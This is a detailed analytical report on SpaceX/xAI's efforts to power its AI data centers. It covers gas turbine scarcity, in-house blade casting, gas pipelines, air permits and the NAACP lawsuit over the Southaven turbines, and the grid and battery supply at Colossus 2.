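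In July 2026 Musk bought APR Energy, which rents out mobile turbines, for about $1 billion. *Elon Musk bought a gas turbine company* (Washenko, 2026) says the purchase will probably supply SpaceX's data centers directly. At the prices Pandey and colleagues give for new jet-derived turbines, $1 billion would pay for only 500 to 590 MW. Buying a rental company provides existing turbines and people who know how to run them, without the wait for new ones to be built. However, it doesn't add to the world's supply of turbines, and SpaceX can't use any that are rented out until they are returned.

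Most of the growth has been at the Southaven plant. Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* gives the state regulator's counts for the summer.

| Date | Turbines at Southaven | Combined rating | According to |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 7 | About 245 MW | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues |
| February 2026 | 27 | About 495 MW | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues |
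| May 2026 | 46 | | Scientific American |
| June 2026 | 60 | | Scientific American |
| July 2026 | 69 | Over 1.2 GW, or about 1.8 GW | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues; Scientific American |

SemiAnalysis put the turbines' total rating in July at "over 1.2 GW", while Scientific American reported about 1,775 MW. The first figure implies that the 42 turbines added since February averaged at least 17 MW, and the second that they averaged 30 MW. Both are common sizes for mobile units. Since the lower figure is a minimum, the higher one may well be right.

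By November the reported count was 89. Some of the 20 additional turbines may belong to the permanent plant SpaceX is building on the same site, which will have 41 turbines rated at about 1.2 GW. The company has said it will remove all 69 temporary turbines over about a year as the permanent ones start up (Morales 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will remove all 69 of its unpermitted turbine power*). The permanent plant will therefore mostly replace capacity at Southaven. It contributes to the 2027 target by freeing mobile turbines for other sites, and Knuhtsen and colleagues report that SpaceX is relocating some. State rules partly determine when the temporary turbines leave, and the newest could stay until July 2027.

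Between February and July, SpaceX added between 0.7 and 1.3 GW of turbines at Southaven, or 0.14 to 0.26 GW a month. Powering 10 GW of new compute entirely on site would require adding 1 GW of output a month through 2027, four to seven times the Southaven rate, even if every turbine ran all the time. SpaceX might reach that rate by installing turbines at several sites at once, if it has enough of them.

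### Why 12 GW of turbines can't supply 12 GW

Turbines break down and need maintenance, so a plant's firm capacity is lower than its turbines' combined rating. For a data center that needs 200 MW, Pandey and colleagues would use nine 30 MW turbines, rated at 270 MW in total. Seven run, an eighth starts if one fails, and the ninth allows for maintenance. With two turbines out, the plant can still produce 210 MW.

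Larger fleets need proportionally fewer spares. Southaven's 41 permanent turbines will average about 29 MW each. Suppose each is out of service 5% of the time, independently of the others. On average two will be out, but sometimes more.

| Turbines out at once | Share of the time the plant has no more than this many out | Output of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95% | 1,080 MW |
| 6 | 99.6% | 1,020 MW |
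| 7 | 99.9% | 1,000 MW |

The US grid supplies power about 99.93% of the time. To come close to that reliability, SpaceX could count on about 1,000 MW from a plant rated at 1,200 MW, or 83% of its capacity. The share could be lower, because turbines sometimes fail together, for example when gas pressure drops.

If firm power is 83% of turbine capacity, 12 GW of firm power takes about 14.5 GW of turbines. The ratio from the nine-turbine example gives 16.2 GW. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, which has 2.3 GW of engines for 1.4 GW of computing load, provides a rough check. The same ratio would give 16.4 GW for SpaceX's 10 GW of compute. The close match is partly luck, because that campus has a larger allowance for cooling than a PUE of 1.2 implies.

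Data centers in hot places need more turbines. Hot air is thinner, so a turbine takes in less of it and produces less power, just when cooling demand is highest. Pandey and colleagues estimate that the 200 MW data center would need ten or eleven turbines in the American Southwest instead of nine. This would apply to Colossus 3 in Arizona and, to some extent, to data centers in Texas.

SpaceX could accept less reliable power, but a small reduction in reliability would save few turbines. A long training run can restart from saved progress after an interruption, so xAI built its early Memphis plants with fewer spares. Meta aims for just 99% availability at some of its AI data centers. In the table, however, going from 99.9% to 99% raises the plant's dependable output by only about 2%. To save many turbines, SpaceX would have to run short of power regularly and slow down its chips each time,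 which customers such as Anthropic and Google may not accept. Grid power can replace some of the spares, and batteries can cover gaps of a few hours.

Knuhtsen and colleagues estimated in November that Musk's companies controlled more than 8 GW of power, compared with more than 9 GW of expected data center capacity. The real gap could be wider. If the 8 GW were all turbine ratings, the firm output would be about 6 to 6.6 GW, enough for 5 to 5.5 GW of compute. This estimate is pessimistic, because any grid power in the total needs no such discount. Even so, SpaceX would need several more gigawatts of generation to run 10 GW of new compute, and most turbine makers have sold out.

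### Why turbines are scarce

In the second quarter of 2026, GE Vernova, the largest US maker, signed contracts for 20 GW of gas turbines and shipped 3 GW. At that shipping rate, it would need 20 months to deliver what it sold in those three months. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of binding orders for on-site power for AI data centers, about 20 GW of them from the same quarter. SpaceX would need 14.5 to 16.4 GW, about a fifth of the 75 GW.

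The blades and vanes in the hot section, just behind the burners, are the hardest parts to make more of. The vanes stand still and direct the gas onto the blades, which spin thousands of times a minute. In modern turbines, the gas reaching these parts is hotter than the melting point of their metal. They withstand this because cooler air flows through narrow channels inside them and because the alloy stays strong when very hot.

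To make a blade, workers first mold a ceramic core in the shape of the internal channels and surround it with wax in the shape of the blade. They build up a ceramic shell around the wax, melt the wax out and pour in a molten nickel alloy under vacuum. For the most demanding blades, a furnace then cools the metal slowly from one end so that it solidifies as a single crystal, because metal normally consists of many small crystals and tends to stretch and crack along the boundaries between them under heat and stress. Workers then dissolve the core, X-ray the part, machine it and coat it. They have to scrap the blade if the core has shifted or a stray crystal has formed, so a new producer can have the right furnaces and still make few usable parts.

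Four companies do most of this work in the West: Precision Castparts, Howmet Aerospace, Consolidated Precision Products and Doncasters. Howmet claims more than half the market. The same companies make castings for jet engines, so power plants compete for them with airlines and air forces. Some of the materials are scarce too, including yttrium, which is subject to Chinese export controls, and the ceramics for the cores.

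These companies could expand, but they are wary because demand collapsed soon after the last building boom. GE shipped more than 60 GW of gas turbines in 2001, at the height of that boom, but its output fell below 10 GW in some years between 2017 and 2022. According to Pandey and colleagues, GE Vernova plans to reach 24 GW a year without enlarging its factories, and Siemens Energy plans to go from about 20 GW to more than 30 GW between 2028 and 2030. The blade casters are much smaller than the turbine makers, so an unneeded new foundry would hurt them more.

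Smaller turbines were easier to get than large ones in late 2025, but makers produce far fewer of them. Caterpillar's Solar Turbines, which makes the 16 MW truck-mounted units, produced an average of about 600 MW a year between 2020 and 2024. At that rate, 12 GW would take 20 years. Caterpillar plans to make two and a half times as many turbines in 2030 as in 2024, which is too late for SpaceX's target.

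### SpaceX's own blade foundry

In August 2026, Vaughan reported signs that Musk intended to make these parts himself (*SpaceX Lays Groundwork For Turbine-Blade Factory to Solve Data Center Power Crunch*). Musk then confirmed on X that SpaceX would cast its own blades and vanes (Tom's Hardware, *SpaceX starts in-house turbine blade manufacturing to boost gas-powered generator output*). He said this would bring generators into service up to 18 months sooner.

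The claim makes sense for a turbine that is complete except for its blades, because a second source of castings could save most of an 18-month wait for them. It is less convincing for a turbine that nobody has started to build. Even if the three-year wait were cut by 18 months, a turbine ordered in August 2026 would not arrive until February 2028. The saving also starts only when the foundry is producing good blades.

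SpaceX has a better chance than most newcomers. It has worked with heat-resistant alloys in its rocket engines for years, and it can afford to scrap a lot of castings while it learns. But a rocket engine runs for minutes at a time, while a blade in a power plant has to last tens of thousands of hours. Tests can speed up some of the wear, but showing that a blade lasts still takes many months of running.

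A turbine also needs a compressor, burners, a rotor, a generator and controls, and Musk's announcement covered only the casting. SpaceX could supply blades to an established manufacturer, which would assemble the machine. This is probably the fastest way to get new turbines, but the manufacturer would have to approve SpaceX's parts before selling the turbine under its own name and warranty. That approval is the main check on quality, because no government agency certifies blades for power plants as aviation regulators do for aircraft. Insurers and lenders usually care about the manufacturer's approval too.

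SpaceX could also fit its blades to turbines it already owns, at its own risk. This would help keep those turbines running, since hot-section parts wear out, but would add little capacity. Designing a complete turbine would give the company the most control but take the longest.

Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company, is turning its jet engine design into a 42 MW power turbine and makes its own blades and vanes. When it announced the turbine, it already had the engine design and a customer for 1.2 GW, but it planned to produce only 200 MW in 2027, then 1 GW in 2028. SpaceX announced its foundry later and has not shown a turbine of its own. If the foundry produced a few hundred megawatts of turbines by the end of 2027, that would be a very good result, and it may well produce none.

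Hsiao (2026), in *Musk tackles key AI power bottleneck with in-house turbine foundry*, thinks the foundry plan could ease a worldwide shortage if it succeeds. That seems right for 2028 and later, but the 2027 target depends far more on the machines SpaceX has already ordered, rented or bought.

### Fuel for 10 GW

Running 10 GW of new simple-cycle turbines also takes 2.2 billion cubic feet of gas a day, about 2% of US production. At a heat rate of 9,500 Btu per kilowatt-hour, the turbines burn 95 billion Btu an hour (10 million kilowatts × 9,500), or 2.28 trillion Btu a day, and a cubic foot of pipeline gas contains about 1,040 Btu. Supplying 12 GW, the full facility power for 10 GW of compute, takes 2.6 billion cubic feet a day.

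Combined-cycle plants can be about 1.5 times as efficient, so they would need roughly a third less gas for the same power. Daniel Cohan, an environmental engineer at Rice University, told Scientific American that SpaceX's "quick and dirty approach" burns more gas and causes more pollution than necessary. SpaceX can afford the extra fuel, but it needs larger pipelines to deliver it.

The country has enough gas, but pipeline capacity may limit how much reaches each site. At full output, the permanent Southaven plant will use about 0.26 billion cubic feet a day. Several interstate pipelines run through the Memphis area and already supply a temporary fleet at least as large. A 6 GW campus in Arizona running entirely on simple-cycle turbines would need about 1.3 billion cubic feet a day, more than a large new branch line can carry.

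The Franklin Farms pipeline in Louisiana shows how long a new gas pipeline can take. It is only 13 miles long and will carry 1 billion cubic feet a day to power plants serving a Meta data center. Its owner filed for federal approval in July 2026 and expects to open it in February 2028, 19 months later, according to Holbrook and colleagues. On the same schedule, a similar project filed in December 2026 would open in July 2028, and SpaceX would need more than two pipelines of that size for 10 GW. Dates can also slip, as with the pipeline for Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico, which was due in August 2026 but had no approved route by then.

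Pipelines are easier to build in Texas, because one that stays within the state needs approval from one state agency instead of the federal energy regulator. Some data center developers there build their own. Near Starbase, the Valley Crossing pipeline can carry about 2.6 billion cubic feet a day to the coast for export to Mexico, roughly what SpaceX needs in total. But Mexico's state power company holds the rights to that capacity, so SpaceX would have to buy some of them or find another supply.

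A pipeline passing close to a site is therefore weak evidence that the site has fuel. Holbrook and colleagues look instead for a firm contract, which guarantees a daily quantity of gas at a particular delivery point. Without one, the pipeline company can cut a customer off when demand is high, as it often is in cold weather. One example Holbrook and colleagues give is a planned Texas campus whose permit application covers 5.2 GW of engines but whose gas contract would supply only enough fuel for about 750 MW.

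Trucks can deliver enough compressed gas to run a new site's first turbines until its pipeline is ready, but 1 GW would take several hundred truckloads a day. SpaceX's larger 2027 sites will need nearby pipelines with spare capacity, and the company will have to contract for that gas well before the turbines arrive.

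## Getting permission to run the turbines

A company in the United States normally needs an air permit before it builds a large gas-fired power plant. SpaceX's AI business has twice run turbines without a permit, first in Memphis and then in Southaven, arguing that the machines were temporary. New sites could start much sooner in 2027 if the company can keep running turbines this way.

### What the Clean Air Act requires

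The Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, leaves most permitting to the states. Each state writes an implementation plan, and once the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approves it, federal courts can enforce the plan. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the civil rights organization's lawsuit over the Southaven plant, cites the main provisions.

A gas-turbine plant is a major source if it could emit 250 tons or more of a regulated pollutant in a year. That total is what the plant would emit at full output all year, unless a permit limits it to less. Where the air officially meets federal standards, as in Southaven's county, a new major source needs a Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) permit before construction starts. The company has to use computer models of how the pollution spreads to show that the plant won't push the air past federal limits.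 Regulators then hear public comments and set emission limits that reflect the best available control technology. Federal law gives them a year to decide once the application is complete. The company also needs an operating permit for a major plant, but it can apply for that after starting up. Smaller plants usually need only a state or county permit, which tends to be quicker.

Turbines often cross the threshold because they emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. These gases form when a flame is hot enough to combine the nitrogen and oxygen in air. Injecting water cools the flame and prevents some of them from forming. Selective catalytic reduction cuts emissions much more by adding ammonia to the exhaust and passing it over a catalyst that turns nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water.

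At the scale SpaceX needs, even a plant with catalysts would exceed 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for a major source. The company's 2025 permit in Memphis limits 247 MW of turbines with catalysts to 87 tons a year, or 0.35 tons per megawatt. At that rate, a plant reaches 250 tons at about 710 MW. The NAACP's estimates for Southaven imply about 5 tons per megawatt for turbines with water injection alone, so two 25 MW turbines would reach 250 tons.

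The law treats mobile sources, such as cars and construction equipment, separately, and Mississippi's plan exempts them from its permits. But under federal turbine standards, even a turbine on a trailer is stationary if it isn't "self-propelled or intended to be propelled while performing its function". In January 2026 the EPA issued new standards with a category for temporary turbines that stay at a site for up to two years. The standards give these turbines looser emission limits but don't exempt them from permits. The EPA also ruled that month that turbines like those at Southaven need permits before they can run, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*, a page by Earthjustice, one of the two legal groups representing the NAACP.

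### Turbines first in Memphis, then in Southaven

xAI began running turbines at Colossus 1 in the summer of 2024 without an air permit. The Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in Memphis, took the view that portable turbines didn't need one if they stayed in one place for less than 364 days. By spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, the NAACP's other legal group, had aerial photographs of 35 turbines at the site. xAI had applied in January for a permit covering 15 of them, and the county granted it on 2 July, about six months later.

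That month, an xAI subsidiary called MZX Tech bought the site of the Southaven plant, less than ten miles away in Mississippi. On 25 July an xAI vice president told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality about plans to install turbines there. Four days later the department replied that the turbines would need no permit as long as each stayed on its trailer and left within 12 months. The first three arrived on 1 August, and there were 27 by early January.

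The company also sought a PSD permit for the 41 turbines of its 1.2 GW permanent plant. The process began around the time the first temporary turbines arrived and took about seven months, with the state's permit board granting the permit in March 2026. The NAACP and two other groups appealed the permit in April, according to an NAACP statement (2026). The plant should be finished in early 2027, according to court documents cited in Our Tupelo's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit*.

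Meanwhile, the number of temporary turbines grew to 69. In May, when there were 46, the state told reporters that the company didn't have to give notice before adding more, according to Mississippi Today's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (2026). On 30 July, the state set limits through the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), in which MZX Tech agreed to bring in no more mobile turbines after 15 July and to shut down each existing one by a fixed date. Any turbines that have appeared at Southaven since 15 July should therefore belong to the permanent plant.

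The order gives the expected output and final date of every temporary turbine. The table adds them up by month.

| Deadline | Turbines that must stop | Output lost (MW) | Turbines that may still run | Output remaining (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first deadline | | | 69 | 1,702 |
| August 2026 | 11 | 273 | 58 | 1,429 |
| December 2026 | 16 | 232 | 42 | 1,197 |
| March 2027 | 7 | 210 | 35 | 987 |
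| April 2027 | 11 | 295 | 24 | 692 |
| May 2027 | 13 | 377 | 11 | 315 |
| June 2027 | 2 | 45 | 9 | 270 |
| July 2027 | 9 | 270 | 0 | 0 |

Thirteen turbines may stay longer than the original 12 months, three of them by five months. The state's reasons were that supply problems had delayed some of the permanent turbines and that these 13 have catalysts that can meet the permanent plant's emission limits. Only 14 of the fleet's 69 turbines have such catalysts, and they provide 11% of its output. The extension weakens the state's argument that the turbines are exempt because they leave within a year, though keeping the cleanest ones makes sense for air quality.

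The Southern Environmental Law Center objected that the state and the company had negotiated in secret, without involving nearby residents, according to Memphis Flyer's *Environmental Groups Call Out SpaceXAI and MDEQ Over Agreed Order*.

### The NAACP's lawsuit

The NAACP and its Mississippi branch sued xAI and MZX Tech on 14 April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, which lets private citizens sue polluters. The NAACP wants a federal court to order pollution controls, impose fines and stop the turbines until they have permits. SpaceX kept expanding the plant after the suit was filed. According to the dates in the state's order, 32 of the 69 temporary turbines, with about 900 MW of output, arrived after that date.

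The company's main defense is that it asked the regulator first and followed the answer. According to *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the company argues that trailer-mounted turbines are temporary mobile units and don't need the permits that stationary plants do. In the July order, the state agreed that running them without permits had not violated Mississippi's rules. The regulator had told Mississippi Today in 2025 that the federal requirements for mobile turbines don't apply to temporary ones.

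Mississippi's leaders have backed the company. The state argues that the suit threatens its ability to regulate its own environment, according to Hardiman's *State of Mississippi defends Elon Musk's Southaven turbines*. Governor Tate Reeves has pointed to xAI's $20 billion investment in the state and the thousands of jobs it is supposed to create.

The plaintiffs reply that the turbines are not actually mobile. They allege in court papers that each one weighs 200,000 pounds and is over 100 feet long, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk's xAI to Shut Down* (2026). The NAACP also points to the concrete pads, gas lines and transformers around the turbines. Mississippi's rules list fifteen kinds of equipment that need no permit, and none of the exemptions depends on how long the equipment stays.

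In June the US Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed. It argued that the executive branch controls enforcement of the law and that national security was at stake. *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) reported that the EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, backed the request. Neither argument requires the turbines to be mobile, so Zeldin could support dismissal without contradicting the EPA's January rule. A court filing also cited Grok's use in US military operations, according to an article on Webull.

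Judge Debra Brown ruled on 19 October that the EPA administrator could join the suit but had no power to end it over the plaintiffs' objections, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). The government had already appealed to the Fifth Circuit federal appeals court, which refused to pause the case.

On 30 October Brown also rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss. She held that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's plan and that citizen suits of this kind are constitutional (Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026). The regulator had told xAI that it considered the turbines exempt, but Brown found that its view didn't bind the court (Stan, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, 2026).

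Brown has not decided whether the company broke the law, but her ruling rejects its most important defense. The company will struggle to win at trial unless a higher court disagrees. Its reliance on the state's letter could still reduce any fine, because judges consider good faith when they set penalties.

Fines alone are unlikely to change SpaceX's plans. The maximum fine is $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $45 million a year. If the court imposed the maximum for one violation at each of the 69 turbines for a full year, the total would be about $3.1 billion. That is at most about a tenth of the yearly rent SemiAnalysis expects for one gigawatt of compute.

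An injunction, a court order to stop running the turbines, would do more damage. In May, the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. The court postponed a hearing set for 24 August, and no ruling on the request had been reported by early December.

Under the state's schedule, an injunction in January 2027 could shut down up to 1,197 MW of temporary turbines. After allowing for spare turbines and cooling, that is enough for about 0.8 GW of compute, or roughly 30% of what SpaceX expects to have running at the end of 2026. The new grid connection could replace much of that power. By June an injunction would affect at most 315 MW, and by mid-July all the temporary turbines should have stopped. The permanent turbines have a permit, which the NAACP is challenging in a separate appeal.

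### Pollution and noise

Most published emission figures estimate what the turbines could emit if they ran at full output all year. The NAACP estimates that the first 27 could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, 580 tons of carbon monoxide, 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde a year. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports later allegations of over 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year. The increase is plausible, since the fleet's output more than tripled between January and July.

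Actual emissions are probably lower, because a plant with spare turbines rarely runs all of them. Thermal images from a flight over the plant on 31 October 2025 showed at least nine of the 18 turbines running, though they captured only one moment.

Measurements at the exhaust stacks would be better evidence, but the state's July order requires them only for the 14 turbines with catalysts, which should be the cleanest. It requires no testing of the other 55, which provide 89% of the output.

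SpaceX said in the summer that monitoring showed local air quality that "continues to meet or exceed EPA standards", according to Memphis Flyer. The NAACP cites several years of readings in Memphis and Southaven's county that exceed the federal limit for ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Both claims could be right, because ozone forms downwind over several hours and a monitor beside the plant could miss it. The high readings began before the Southaven plant opened, so they can't show how much ozone the plant added.

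Researchers at the University of Tennessee compared satellite readings from before and after Colossus 1 opened and found that peak nitrogen dioxide levels nearby had risen by 79%. But peaks depend heavily on the weather and are a weak guide to what people breathe over a year. Tests for the city of Memphis in June 2025 found no dangerous pollution levels at three sites, but they covered only a short period and did not measure ozone.

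The evidence that the turbines have harmed people's health is less direct. Research links these pollutants to asthma attacks, heart disease and early death, and formaldehyde can cause cancer. The nearest homes are half a mile from the plant and an elementary school is a mile away, according to Earthjustice. The NAACP's complaint describes members who stay indoors more and worry about existing lung problems, but it doesn't identify any illnesses that the turbines caused. Showing such a link would take years of medical records and better estimates of exposure.

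Noise has led to a second lawsuit. In June 2026 residents filed a proposed class action in federal court, arguing that the plant had reduced their quality of life and the value of their homes, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*. One NAACP member who lives less than a mile away wears earplugs to sleep.

The companies asked the court to dismiss several of the claims, saying they rested on "flawed legal theories", according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*. The residents have since agreed to drop SpaceX itself from the case, as reported in Law360's *Residents Ask To Drop SpaceX From Data Center Noise Suit*, but their claims against its subsidiaries remain.

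xAI said in July that it was spending millions of dollars on sound walls, silencers and quieter turbines. These measures are cheap compared with lost computing time, so the noise suit is more likely to raise costs than to shut down the plant.

### Permits on a 2027 schedule

SpaceX got its two permits near Memphis quickly. Tennessee took about six months to approve a plant small enough to avoid PSD review, and Mississippi took about seven months to approve one five times as large. In Texas, a generator that stays below the major-source threshold can often get a standard permit within a couple of months. A larger plant needs full PSD review, which often takes most of a year, though companies can pay to speed it up.

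To run turbines with a PSD permit by December 2027, SpaceX would have to apply by about March 2027 if the review took seven months and installation took two. If the review took a year, it would need to have applied already. Both cases assume that the turbines are ready when the permit arrives. At Southaven, going from application to a finished permanent plant will take at least 17 months. At that pace, a site that applied in December 2026 would finish in May 2028 at the earliest.

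Mobile turbines can fill this gap in practice. They let SpaceX start running Colossus 2 more than a year before its permanent plant was due, and no court had shut the turbines down by the time Brown ruled in October. A turbine that has to leave Southaven can also go to another site and, if regulators there take Mississippi's original view, stay for another year.

Brown's decision has raised the legal risk. It doesn't bind judges elsewhere, but it gives opponents a model, and the federal definition of a stationary turbine is the same in every state. Approval from a state regulator may not protect the company from a citizen suit. Texas is also in the Fifth Circuit, so if that court agreed with Brown about the turbines, its reasoning would carry great weight in Texas. Arizona and Tennessee are in other circuits. A final ruling could easily come after 2027, and SpaceX may decide that the extra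 computing time is worth the risk.

Permits matter most where there is no other source of power. SpaceX reportedly plans to run the Terafab chip factory in Texas without a grid connection. If it adds a data center there, neither the factory nor the data center can start until SpaceX has permission to run the turbines.

A single 500 MW data center would need about 720 MW of turbines, including spares. With good catalysts, the turbines could emit about 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, almost exactly the major-source threshold. SpaceX could stay below it by accepting a legal limit on running hours, and might then qualify for the faster Texas permit. But regulators can count neighboring plants under the same owner as one source, so this approach would work for the first building at most. The factory's power needs could push the site over the threshold sooner.

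## Balancing turbines, grid power and batteries at Colossus 2

Colossus 2 is the only large SpaceX site with enough public figures to compare the power its chips need with the power available. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute than Google's entire lifetime*, published on 5 November 2026, makes one such comparison. According to ServerNews' summary, the complex has 89 gas turbines that can generate about 2.5 GW, but environmental rules let SpaceX use only 1.24 GW of that. Another 1.2 GW comes from the grid. This supposedly leaves the company 300 MW short of the 2.4 GW it planned for the end of the year.

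The sum doesn't work as stated, because 1.24 GW and 1.2 GW add up to 2.44 GW, slightly more than the plan. The complex has a shortfall only if it needs more than 2.4 GW.

### What the chips need

On 25 September Musk posted the number of chips at Colossus 2 and the dates for the next three batches (quoted in Heffernan, 2026, *SpaceX: The Road to 10 Gigawatts*). The table converts his numbers to gigawatts, using the 1.9 kilowatts per GB200 and 2 kilowatts per GB300 implied by SpaceX's prospectus.

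| Date | GPUs at Colossus 2 | Nameplate compute (GW) | Facility power at a PUE of 1.2 (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 September 2026 | 550,000 | 1.09 | 1.31 |
| Early October 2026 | 770,000 | 1.53 | 1.84 |
| November 2026 (planned) | 990,000 | 1.97 | 2.36 |
| Late December 2026 (hoped for) | 1,210,000 | 2.41 | 2.89 |

The last row matches the planned 2.4 GW, so that figure is almost certainly nameplate compute, which excludes cooling and power losses, although ServerNews describes it as power supply. With 14% added for overhead, the complex needs 2.74 GW, which is 300 MW more than the 2.44 GW available. At a PUE of 1.2, the shortfall would be 450 MW. ServerNews doesn't explain its calculation, so this is an inference, but it fits the numbers well.

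Independent evidence supports the first half of the table. Epoch AI's forecast of 1.53 GW with the third building matches the early October figure, and that building was running by late October. The later rows rely on Musk's statements. He expected the December batch only "if we get lucky". Without that batch, the complex needs about 2.36 GW, so 2.44 GW would be enough.

SpaceX forecasts that it will have 2.5 to 3 GW at year-end. Colossus 1 has roughly 0.3 GW, so the two complexes would have about 2.7 GW with the December chips and 2.3 GW without them. Unless other sites make up the difference, SpaceX can meet its forecast only by installing the December chips, which would leave Colossus 2 short of power.

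### What the turbines can supply

The 1.24 GW limit is the approximate capacity of the 41 permanent turbines in the Southaven plant's air permit and excludes the temporary turbines beside them. Under the state's schedule, 1.43 GW of temporary turbines could still run in early November, and 1.2 GW after the December deadlines. The limit therefore applies to the whole plant only after July 2027, when the last temporary turbine has to stop.

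The 2.5 GW figure probably combines the temporary and permanent turbines. In mid-May, Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, listed about 59 temporary turbines totaling 1.3 GW and 41 permanent ones, none yet installed, totaling 1.2 GW. Those add up to 2.5 GW but about 100 turbines, so the November count of 89 must have a different basis. If the 11 turbines with August deadlines were gone by then, the 89 would be 48 temporary and 41 permanent turbines, rated at 2.3 GW in total. Some of the permanent turbines may have been on their foundations but not ready to run.

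Heffernan also lists the 900 MW joint venture with Solaris as a separate source of power. The venture's machines are probably among those already at Southaven, so adding the 900 MW would count them twice.

### What the grid can supply

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is a federally owned power company that serves about 10 million people in seven states, mostly by selling electricity wholesale to local utilities. One of these is Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), the city-owned utility that delivers power to homes and businesses. In Mississippi, Entergy Mississippi and a cooperative that buys from TVA serve the area around Southaven. Neither is publicly known to help supply Colossus 2, which gets its power directly from the Southaven plant.

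MLGW supplied a total of less than 160 MW to Colossus 1 and the Memphis part of Colossus 2, according to a Memphis Commercial Appeal report cited by Voltgrid News. Cleanview lists 300 MW of grid power for Colossus 1 alone, which may include power that MLGW had agreed to supply but was not yet delivering. By either figure, Colossus 2 could have got little of its power from MLGW.

The larger supply comes directly from TVA. On 20 August 2026 its board approved an item that TVA (2026) listed only as "Load Greater than 100 megawatts". The Commercial Appeal identified the unnamed customer as MZX Tech, which owns the Southaven plant. West Kentucky Star's *TVA board meets in Murray; approves more power for Musk supercomputer* explains that 100 MW is the size above which a load needs TVA's approval. The wording of the vote is therefore compatible with Musk's later figure of "almost a gigawatt", which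 Voltgrid News pointed out was up to ten times the 100 MW on record.

TVA had confirmed by 2 December that Colossus 2 was connected, according to IT之家's *马斯克宣布 SpaceX Colossus 2 数据中心接入美国最大公共电网，新增近 1 吉瓦供电* (2026), a Chinese news report. The line runs at 500 kilovolts, a voltage utilities use to move large amounts of power over long distances, so it could plausibly carry a gigawatt. The gigawatt figure still comes from Musk. According to the same report, gas was expected to remain the main source of power at first, with the grid's share rising gradually, so the full gigawatt may not have been available on the first day.

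The connection came less than four months after the board's vote, partly because SpaceX agreed to build the lines and transformers itself. SpaceX also has to pay TVA's new rate for data centers above 5 MW, which is about 10% higher than before. Hardiman reports in *TVA hikes electric rates on Memphis data centers* that data centers will also pay far more for access to the grid. These costs are small compared with the rent SpaceX can earn from the chips.

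TVA may find it harder to supply a second gigawatt. Figures from the policy group ThinkTennessee (2026) imply that TVA has about 41 GW of summer generating capacity, so Colossus 2 alone could take more than 2% of it. TVA is building 4.12 GW of new capacity, about a quarter of which would equal the gigawatt for Colossus 2, and is considering another 3 GW. Demand from other customers is also growing.

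### The corrected budget

The table puts the supplies together for two dates. It uses the turbines' full ratings and leaves out MLGW's small contribution.

| | End of December 2026 (GW) | August 2027 (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary turbines | 1.2 | 0 |
| Permanent turbines | Unknown, up to 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Direct supply from TVA | Almost 1 | Almost 1 |
| Total | About 2.2, plus the permanent turbines running | About 2.2 |
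| Needed without the December chips | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Needed with the December chips | 2.9 | 2.9 |

SpaceX could get through the winter without a shortfall. About seven permanent turbines would cover the lower need and about 25 would cover the higher one, not counting spares.

Power becomes tighter from the spring of 2027, as the temporary turbines are removed. By August the complex would be short by 0.2 to 0.7 GW at full load, even if every permanent turbine worked. If SpaceX counts only on the plant's firm capacity of about 1 GW, the shortfall would be 0.4 to 0.9 GW. The reported 300 MW is within the first range, but it fits the summer of 2027 better than the end of 2026. Adding more chips at Colossus 2 during 2027 would increase the shortfall.

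SpaceX could close the gap by buying more power from TVA, getting a permit for more turbines, or sending new chips to other sites. Batteries can help with some shortages, but not with this one if it lasts.

### What the batteries do

In *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center*, Canary Media counted 720 Tesla Megapacks, batteries the size of a shipping container, in a satellite image from July. By October Heffernan put the battery's capacity at 3.3 gigawatt-hours (GWh), the energy that 3.3 gigawatts delivers in an hour. In early November Knuhtsen and colleagues reported that SpaceX was installing 5.9 GWh, with more to come.

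ServerNews reports 1,377 Megapacks. At that count, 5.9 GWh works out to 4.3 MWh per unit, a reasonable capacity for a Megapack, so the two November figures are consistent. SpaceX seems to have nearly doubled the battery since July. Neither SpaceX nor Tesla had confirmed the July count or published specifications, according to Novaknown's *AI’s Battery Backup Still Leaves Your Air With 69 Gas Turbines* (2026).

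The batteries most often smooth out rapid changes in demand. During a training run, tens of thousands of GPUs calculate at full power, then pause at the same time to exchange results, so their power use drops together. It also drops when they save their progress or when a fault stops the run. Meta's engineers reported that such swings could reach tens of megawatts almost instantly, in a passage quoted by SemiAnalysis.

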